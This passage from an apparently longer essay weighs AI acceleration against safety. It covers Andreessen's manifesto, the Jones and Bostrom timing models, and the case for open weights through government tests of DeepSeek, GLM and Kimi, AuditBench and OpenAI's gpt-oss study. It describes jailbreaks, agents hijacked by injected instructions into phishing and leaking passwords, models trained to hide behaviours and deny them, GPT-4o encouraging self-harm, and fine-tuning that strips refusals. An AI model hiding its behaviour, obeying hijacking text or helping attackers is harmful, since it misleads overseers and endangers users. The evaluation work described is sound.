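Murder normally means intentional killing, and a legislator who votes for safety tests does not intend anyone to die. The argument is also one-sided, because if people who cause a delay are responsible for the resulting deaths, then developers who rush a release should be responsible for the deaths that result from it.

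Andreessen then lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. They include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the usual name for teams that deal with abuse on online platforms. He is harshest about the precautionary principle, which he calls "deeply immoral" and thinks would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. The list also includes monopolies and regulatory capture, so he shares at least one worry with the campaigners who signed Mozilla's statement.

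Andreessen says that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy and that he is not a utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed on both counts in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto's passages against central planning and universal basic income are hard to read as apolitical. Vitalik Buterin, who shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, replied the next month that people should choose which technologies to speed up.

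Andreessen doesn't seem to have changed his mind since. On 1 January 2026 his firm, a16z, re-released Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation between its two founders. That month it also reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a summary repeating that open markets should shape AI and that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. But the firm also signed the much more cautious industry letter of July 2026.

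### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen ends his manifesto with a list of "patron saints" in place of footnotes. The first two are pseudonymous accounts on X, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, whose owners helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the research on extinction risk. In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had started the chip company Extropic.

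The founders apply an idea from physics to civilisation. Some physicists think that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to form structures that absorb and dissipate it well, and that this helps explain the origin of life. The founders see intelligence and markets as further ways of capturing energy, so they believe that technological growth continues a tendency of the universe and that attempts at central control work against it. They want civilisation to use ever more energy and become ever more intelligent.

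Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should help the process along. A tumour also captures energy and grows.

Andreessen shares the founders' conclusion about speed but not all of their reasons. The founders profess no special loyalty to biological life, so they need not see it as a failure if machines eventually take humanity's place. Andreessen borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, a philosopher who described capitalism as a process that escapes human control, but he insists that the machine "works for us". He wants technology to support 50 billion people or more. Strong evidence that advanced AI would displace humanity should therefore count heavily against Andreessen's position, but much less against the founders'.

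### The cost of delay as a sum

Andreessen gives no figures for the lives that a slower pace would cost, but his claim has a simple structure. A delay is worth its cost only if:

(reduction in the chance of catastrophe) × (loss in a catastrophe) > (years of delay) × (benefit lost per year)

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, or 600,000 a year. A two-year delay would then result in 1.2 million deaths that AI would have prevented. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8.2 billion people. Counting only people now alive, the delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.015 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.98%.

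Now suppose that AI would prevent every death from every cause. Two years of delay would cost 120 million lives, and the necessary reduction in risk rises to about 1.5 percentage points. Other combinations work the same way:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Six months' delay | Two years' delay | Ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 points | 0.015 points | 0.07 points |
| 10% | 0.04 points | 0.15 points | 0.7 points |
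| 100% | 0.4 points | 1.5 points | 7.3 points |

The example favors Andreessen in some ways. It assumes that the benefits would begin at once, although new drugs need trials and hospitals are slow to change. It also treats a delay to the most advanced models as a delay to all the medical benefits of AI, even though doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. And it leaves out future generations; counting them would make extinction a far greater loss. On the other hand, it counts only the deaths AI might prevent, and ignores the poverty, illness and other hardship it might relieve.

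### Whether delay lowers the risk at all

Even though these thresholds look low, a delay may not be justified, because it may not reduce the risk. If nobody learns anything useful about safety in two years, the 1.2 million people die and the risk stays the same. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% can therefore consistently oppose a pause.

The manifesto does not estimate how delay affects risk. The June essay suggests that Andreessen puts the chance of extinction at about zero, in which case delay could not reduce it. His conclusion would then depend on the claim that AI cannot have dangerous goals, which counting the lives lost to delay does not support. He thinks slowing down would worsen the dangers he does accept, because China would catch up and defenders would have weaker tools.

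The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of advanced AI, has developed this objection more fully. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Development might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI makes a sudden and more dangerous jump once the pause ends. A temporary pause might become permanent, or might come so early that people conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help.

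All of these are plausible, but so are the benefits of a pause. Researchers could use the time to test models and develop safeguards, and governments could write better rules. No country has tried a long pause, so there is very little direct evidence about which effects would be larger. The answer probably depends on who has to pause, when, and what they do in the meantime.

### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

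The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI until

v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk, and v is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. The idea behind the formula is that as people get richer, another increase in income matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the United States v is now about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. With 10% growth and 1% risk, g / δ is 10, so society should stop when v has risen from 6 to 10.

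How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefits of extra consumption diminish. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (log utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is about one in three. If the benefits diminish faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, g / δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all.

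Jones describes the annual risks as "completely made up", so nobody should quote the one-in-three figure as his estimate of an acceptable gamble. The useful part is how much the answer moves. In a richer model he replaces the annual risk with a single risk at launch, and calculates the highest chance of extinction that would be worth taking:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
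|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (near log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. The value of longer lives does not diminish in the same way relative to that of avoiding extinction, because a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both improve a person's chance of staying alive. If Jones is right, Andreessen's best case for taking risks is the medical one, but his manifesto gives it only a few sentences and argues mostly from growth and abundance.

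The dispute is mainly about whether to wait while the risk falls, an option Jones acknowledges leaving out. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. After an error in the code was fixed in August 2025, a pause was the best choice for some parameter values. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and would accept less risk.

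Governments can reduce the danger by spending money as well as by waiting. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. On that basis, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. An early draft of the paper compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Someone who wants AI as soon as possible could support spending on this scale, but it would be hard to do so while treating "risk management" as an enemy.

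### Nick Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. He includes waiting as an option, and he considers only the interests of people now alive, of whom 170,000 die every day.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

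(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit drops to 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Few people who want a delay want it to last forever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait varies widely. It is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and more than nine years if the risk starts at 50%. If safety research doesn't lower the risk, the best choice is to launch at once, unless the risk is close to 99%.

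The shorter waits depend heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate. If people have 40 years left on average, that rate is 2.5% a year, or about 205 million deaths annually. Bostrom's own daily figure implies about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76% of the population. Using that rate in his formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years. Death rates among people now alive will rise as they age, so a full calculation would give a somewhat shorter wait, but the model still seems to exaggerate the harm of a short delay.

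Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research proceeds at a constant rate. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. This favours moving quickly until that point, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His advice differs from both the 2023 pause letter, whose signatories wanted to stop much earlier, and Andreessen's objection to any deceleration. It is closer to the employees' letter of July 2026, which requested tools that would make a later slowdown possible.

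He also finds that safety tests improve the expected outcome in all eight scenarios he models, if the people in charge act on the results. This finding lends some support to mandatory tests before release. But he doubts that governments could specify the criteria precisely enough, and says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, understandably calls the accelerationism in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent". Under one set of assumptions, including a starting risk of 50%, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is when there is still about a 21% chance that everyone will die. Bostrom reaches results like this partly because he gives no weight to people who might be born later. A reply posted under the LessWrong version of the paper defends it as a study of one component of a fuller moral view. That seems reasonable,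 but it means that anyone who cares whether humanity has a future can't use these figures alone to decide when to launch.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. His argument doesn't always favour waiting, because AI might reduce other dangers to humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger from AI against these other dangers and was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

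### Selective history, unequal gains and harms without a price

Other critics object to the manifesto's picture of technology as a whole. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* criticizes its absolutist framing for leaving no room for disagreement or fact-checking. According to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel published counterarguments.

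Andreessen's history of technology is selective. He credits technology with vaccines, electric light and the Green Revolution in farming, but doesn't mention asbestos, leaded petrol or the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, all of which governments had to restrict. He also says the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern.

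Nuclear power is still a good example for Andreessen. Coal kills hundreds of times more people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, so countries that chose coal out of fear of nuclear accidents probably lost lives as a result. In a discussion of the same example on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one commenter argued instead that no calculation would persuade the public to accept a few Chernobyls every decade. That is a point about politics, and Andreessen could reply that the public would be wrong.

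Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* makes a milder version of his case. It argues that people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, and that even universal literacy might eventually doom humanity by lowering birth rates. A species that never invented anything for fear of extinction would be making a poor choice. This is a good argument against precaution as a general rule, but it doesn't show that every such fear is equally speculative. The historical record doesn't help much either, because it can only include technologies that humanity survived, such as leaded petrol, which people could then ban.

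Andreessen's main evidence on how the gains from technology are distributed is an estimate that inventors keep only 2% of them. The estimate, which Nordhaus made for American businesses between 1948 and 2001, measures how much producers capture, not how the remaining 98% is divided. That division can be very uneven for a long time. In Britain, real wages barely rose for decades during the early Industrial Revolution, even as output per worker grew.

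Andreessen also says that comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. Comparative advantage means people will have something worth trading, but it sets no minimum on what they earn. If a machine can do a job for a few cents, the wage for that job could fall to about the same level. In the a16z essay, he replies that prices would collapse too, so even poor people could afford almost anything. This may be true of software and many manufactured goods, but it is less plausible for land.

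Fairness can also be a reason to develop AI faster. Jones points out that poor people would rationally accept more risk for higher living standards, and Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have the least time to wait. Both arguments depend on the benefits reaching these people fairly soon.

Andreessen relies on market discipline, in which a seller who does badly loses customers, but this works less well when the harm falls on other people. If someone uses an AI model to make and release a pathogen, most of the victims will have neither bought nor sold the model, so its price will not reflect what they lose. Economists call this an externality, and it is a standard reason for regulation even among people who like markets. Andreessen replies that making a bioweapon is already a crime and that defenders will have AI too. But the threat of prison may not deter an attacker who is prepared to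 die, and a court can't make a company pay more than it owns. Andreessen thinks there is "no question" that AI would make the world much safer if people put enough effort into using it for defence, but he offers no evidence that defence would keep up with attack.

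## The claim that public scrutiny makes AI safer

Andreessen expects markets and defensive AI to contain most of the harm, while Mozilla's signatories put more trust in public scrutiny. Scrutiny makes an open-weight model safer only if outsiders study the model and find a fault, someone repairs it, and the repair reaches the model's users.

Closed models can benefit from scrutiny too. The outsiders who found that GPT-4o was encouraging self-harm had no access to its weights, and OpenAI could withdraw the faulty version for everyone. So the case for openness depends on how much more outsiders can do with published weights than through a company's service.

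### Two cases from open-source software

Open-source software offers some good examples of scrutiny making technology safer. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression program included in most Linux systems, and found a back door planted by a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. Freund could follow the problem through the code without asking anyone's permission. He caught it when the bad versions had reached only a few, mostly experimental, Linux releases, and distributors quickly went back to older versions of XZ Utils.

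The Heartbleed bug is the usual counterexample. From 2012 to 2014, OpenSSL, free software that encrypts web traffic, was missing one length check, which let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords, at around half a million websites. The code was public throughout, but hardly anyone was checking it, and the project had one full-time developer. The fix took a few lines, but almost three years later the search engine Shodan still found nearly 200,000 vulnerable devices.

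Publishing code therefore allows people to scrutinize it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that releasing a model's weights makes it more likely that someone will find harmful flaws, but that this is "not guaranteed".

A language model is also much harder to inspect than OpenSSL. A programmer can point to the line where OpenSSL's length check should be, but nobody can read through the weights that make up almost all of a language model, such as the 120 billion in gpt-oss-120b, and point to the ones that make it give bad advice. The XZ attacker took advantage of a similar problem by hiding malicious code in compressed test files, which reviewers don't read.

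A model's training data and training code are the closest thing it has to source code, and most open-weight developers don't release them. DeepSeek has described how it gathered data for its V3 model, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company doesn't make clear which material it crawled from the web and which came from existing datasets. Without access to the data, outsiders can't check whether someone planted harmful examples in it.

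### What weights add to an outsider's tests

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester see all the internal computation and fine-tune the model.

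Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. Outside testers of unreleased closed models generally get only black-box access, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Their access is often brief. Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

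Some research is impossible without access to a model's internals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that this includes some of UK AISI's own work on model transparency. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

Downloadable weights also make experiments repeatable. A company can update or retire the model behind its service at any time, so a researcher who reports a fault may be unable to test the same model a few months later. A downloaded copy stays the same, so anyone who doubts the result can rerun the experiment.

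Finally, the developer can't see or interfere with the tests when the tester runs the model on a private server. A company that hosts the model can see the test questions, limit the number of queries or close the tester's account. It could also train its next model on the questions.

### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

The best-documented outside tests of open models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

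In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

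CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that DeepSeek had exaggerated the model's performance. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that it was about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI put the gap at eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and included some whose questions were not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that a faulty set-up hadn't caused the poor results.

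Z.ai, a Beijing company, released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 without reporting any results on cyberattack abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers all three. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of using Z.ai's own service. It found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. The refusals seem to depend largely on whether the user admits to bad intentions.

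The first test of Kimi K3 shows that evaluators can do less without a model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models.

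These results are useful to anyone choosing a model, and developers had not reported many of them. But nearly all of the tests are black-box tests, which CAISI could in principle have run through a company's service, though having the weights gave it control over the conditions. In an earlier evaluation, for example, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Finding this required asking questions in several languages but did not require examining the model's internals.

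CAISI is also not a neutral party. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The comparison of safeguards in the GLM-5.2 report is a little unfair, because CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. This is a sensible way to assess what a downloader gets, but a poor guide to which company takes more care. Because GLM-5.2 is open, a sceptic can download it and repeat the public benchmarks, but has to trust CAISI's results on the private ones.

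### Does seeing the internals help to find faults?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

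The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied text fragments for the suspect model to continue, and did not examine the suspect model's internals.

Tools that used the models' internals helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. One tool, which alters the internal computation to push the model towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

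This result counts against the claim that outsiders need a model's weights to find hidden faults. A public chat service may still not be enough, because the most successful tools bypass the usual chat format, which many services don't allow. But a company could let testers do this without publishing the weights. The result may change as tools for reading a model's internals improve, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

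The way the experiment was done is better evidence for openness than its results. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, yet they built their test models from Meta's weights, with a second set based on Alibaba's Qwen, and released them publicly. They could not have released test models built from Claude without publishing Claude's weights.

Even with ten guesses, the best tool failed in 42% of the investigations. A downloaded model could pass every test and still have something wrong with it. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raises the same worry about Chinese open-weight models, whose behaviour may differ from that of other models in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

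### From a known fault to a repaired model

Repairing a model usually means training it further, which can cause new problems, and no test can cover every possible input to confirm that the fault is gone. Open weights are an advantage here because a company whose DeepSeek agent keeps getting hijacked can try to fix the model without waiting for DeepSeek. But fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, so a change made for some other purpose may undo the repair.

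*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai itself. It lists independent scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights, but concedes that an update works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. The House Homeland Security Committee says that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A model's developer may therefore not know whom to tell about an urgent fix.

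Heartbleed shows that software has this problem too. But the owner of a vulnerable server nearly always wants the repair once they hear about it, while whether the user of an AI model wants one depends on the fault. A business wants its agent to resist hijacking and will probably install a version that does, but a criminal who uses GLM-5.2 to attack other people's computers doesn't think it's a fault that the model helps with attacks, and will keep the old copy.

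Scrutiny of open models therefore works much better against faults that hurt the user than against faults that let the user hurt someone else. The economists whose statement Mozilla organised made nearly the same distinction, between safe products and malicious misuse, and their optimism about safe products looks justified. Public testing can even help people who want to misuse a model, because they can learn from the results which one to download. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

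### What would make AI like encryption

For the economists' comparison with early fears about encryption to hold, at least two things would have to be alike.

One assumption is that experience so far is a good guide to the future. Strong encryption already made messages unreadable in the 1990s, and later versions couldn't improve on that much, so the harm it could do was visible fairly early. AI models keep gaining new abilities, so several years of mostly harmless open releases are good evidence about models of the same strength but much weaker evidence about the next ones.

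The benefits would also have to depend on openness. Online shopping needed strong encryption in every browser and shop. Many of AI's benefits reach people through closed services, but some that the economists care about most, such as affordable tools for non-profits and new firms, may depend more on open models.

Encryption also supports a different argument, closer to Mozilla's claim about scrutiny. Cryptographers prefer published designs because outsiders can attack them and expose the weak ones. In 1997 the US government invited researchers anywhere to submit designs for a new encryption standard. Experts spent the next few years trying to break the candidates in public, and in 2000 the government chose a Belgian design.

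This works because a good design stays secure even when it is public, as long as the user's key stays secret. A published model has no equivalent of the key. Its refusals are part of the same weights as its abilities, and someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Public attacks can show that a model's safeguards are weak, but they can't prevent this retraining.

### Access without publication

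Researchers can sometimes study a model's weights without having a copy of them. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which vetted outsiders can run some grey-box and white-box tests while the model stays on the company's computers. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer, could give deeper access without exposing sensitive information, but they require all parties to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues think white-box access suits models that are much more capable than earlier ones, or cases where the decision to release depends on the results. Evaluators would also benefit from more time, since with several weeks they can design tests for the particular model and repeat the ones that go wrong.

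Vetted researchers could in some ways see more than someone who downloads a model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists things an auditor may need, including training data, source code, usage logs and "helpful-only" versions of a model, which don't refuse requests. Published weights include none of these. Vetted researchers can also find faults before release, and the developer of a closed model can then repair it for everyone.

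They lack independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that, in practice, the developer decides who gets access and how much. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. Vetting also excludes people nobody thought to invite. It would have excluded Freund, who was not an auditor of XZ Utils.

Legal protection for independent testing would deal with part of this. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbour" by promising not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. This would be a small burden for a company, and researchers without connections could take part. It would work well for faults that show up in ordinary answers, as GPT-4o's did. But it wouldn't give researchers access to the model's internals, and the company could still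 retire the model before anyone repeated the test.

Evaluators who work inside a company could examine models that it uses internally and never releases. Neither open weights nor a safe harbour can reveal those models. Nuclear power provides a precedent, as the US regulator has stationed resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. The usual danger is that inspectors grow too close to the company. Confidentiality may also prevent the evaluators from publishing enough for others to check their work.

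Developers who want to publish a model's weights can have it scrutinized first. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access before release, or releasing the model to progressively larger groups. Özcan and colleagues would allow each wider release only if the model has been shown to be safe. This seems clearly better than testing only after publication, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. It takes time, though, and the 11 days between Kimi K3's announcement and its planned release were probably too few.

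If a closed developer cooperates, vetted access and legal protection could probably let researchers find most of the faults they could find with open weights. They would mainly lose exact replication and the freedom to alter a model and share the result, but they can get much of that from older models. Llama 3.3 was more than a year old when *AuditBench* came out, so the study doesn't show that every new frontier model needs to be open. Older models are a poor substitute only when the behaviour being studied appears just in the strongest ones.

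The case for open weights is strongest where the developer would not cooperate with evaluators. CAISI could test DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own terms because it could download them, and neither company seems at all likely to give a US government agency white-box access to a closed model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that policies focused only on restricting open weights may reduce visibility more than they reduce risk. If American pressure led Chinese developers to keep their best models closed, American evaluators would have to use whatever service those companies offered, as they did in the first week of Kimi K3.

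## Judging open releases by the risk they add

Public scrutiny does little to stop people who want to use a model to hurt others. Defenders of open models usually answer that worry by arguing that a published model should be judged by how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. This was a central argument of the March 2024 letter to the Commerce Department. Mozilla's summary of the letter cited research from Stanford and Princeton that had found limited evidence of new risks from open models.

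### Risk with the release, minus risk without it

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk "the critical question". As a formula, it is

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the weights − risk if it doesn't

Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack next year is 1% if a developer keeps its model private and 1.02% if it publishes the weights. The marginal risk of publishing is 0.02 percentage points, a relative increase of 2%. A 1.02% chance may still be far too high, but publishing the weights adds very little to it.

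It is hard to decide what the world would look like without the release. Bommasani and colleagues, like the signatories of the 2024 letter, compare an open model with closed models and older technologies, but a developer can also compare it with the open-weight models that anyone can already download. The choice matters a great deal because a model can be a big advance on web search without improving on last month's open models.

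The same group developed the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). They reviewed seven studies of how people might misuse open models and found the analysis of marginal risk incomplete in six. They added that this gap left the studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but didn't make them wrong.

Their own two assessments show that the standard doesn't always favour openness. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers had used tools for this for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused clear harm.

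The assessment of software vulnerabilities has held up poorly. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and they knew of no case in which criminals had used open models to attack software. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This doesn't settle whether defenders gain even more from such models, but it shows that an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date within a couple of years.

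### Six steps, applied to biological weapons

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their method from computer security. It has six steps, which work like this for the fear that an open model will help someone make a biological weapon:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst has to say who the attacker is, because a lone novice and a state laboratory need very different help. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time.
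2. Estimate the existing risk. A good deal of information about dangerous pathogens is already online. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model did not significantly improve on access to the internet.
3. List the existing defences. Some companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order, for example, and health agencies watch for unusual outbreaks.
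4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Ideally, researchers would compare what similar people can do with the open model, with a search engine, and with a closed model whose safeguards work only as well as they do in practice.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Governments could require every DNA supplier to check orders, which would stop some attackers whichever model they had used.
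6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. A low estimate might assume that the main obstacle is practical skill in the laboratory, not information. If later models became good at teaching that skill, the estimate would have to change.

The evidence at the second step has changed. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The two studies from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current models.

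Someone who completes all six steps still won't know whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of. They also leave out AI takeover, which they call speculative.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b is probably the best-known attempt to measure marginal risk before a release. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. So they trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, to comply with every request and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

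OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve gpt-oss but could not build a model like it from scratch. They trained the biology version to answer questions in the field using a web browser, and trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI has not released either version.

Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

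| | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on average in four outside tests | Worse on every test where either model scored |
| Compared with open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing in the outside tests | Not compared |
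| Compared with people | Still below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No human baseline; solved none of the simulated networks without hints |

The extra training improved the model much more in biology than in hacking, where it failed mainly because it used time and tools poorly. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to biological risk but did not substantially advance what was possible, and OpenAI published the weights.

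Testing the altered model was an improvement on counting refusals, but the comparison is uneven. OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so those models may have been more dangerous than their scores indicate, and gpt-oss may add less risk than it appears to. The comparison with o3 understates the risk gpt-oss adds, because in biology OpenAI used a version of o3 that never refuses. Wallace and colleagues chose it to represent the most that an attacker could get out of o3 by tricking it. Real attackers would have had to use the ordinary service, where OpenAI could notice them and close their accounts.

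Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes, such as troubleshooting ordinary experiments, for the steps that matter, and none measured whether real novices did better with the model's help. And OpenAI was assessing its own product. Wallace and colleagues are fairly open about the technical limits, including small training sets and margins of error several points wide.

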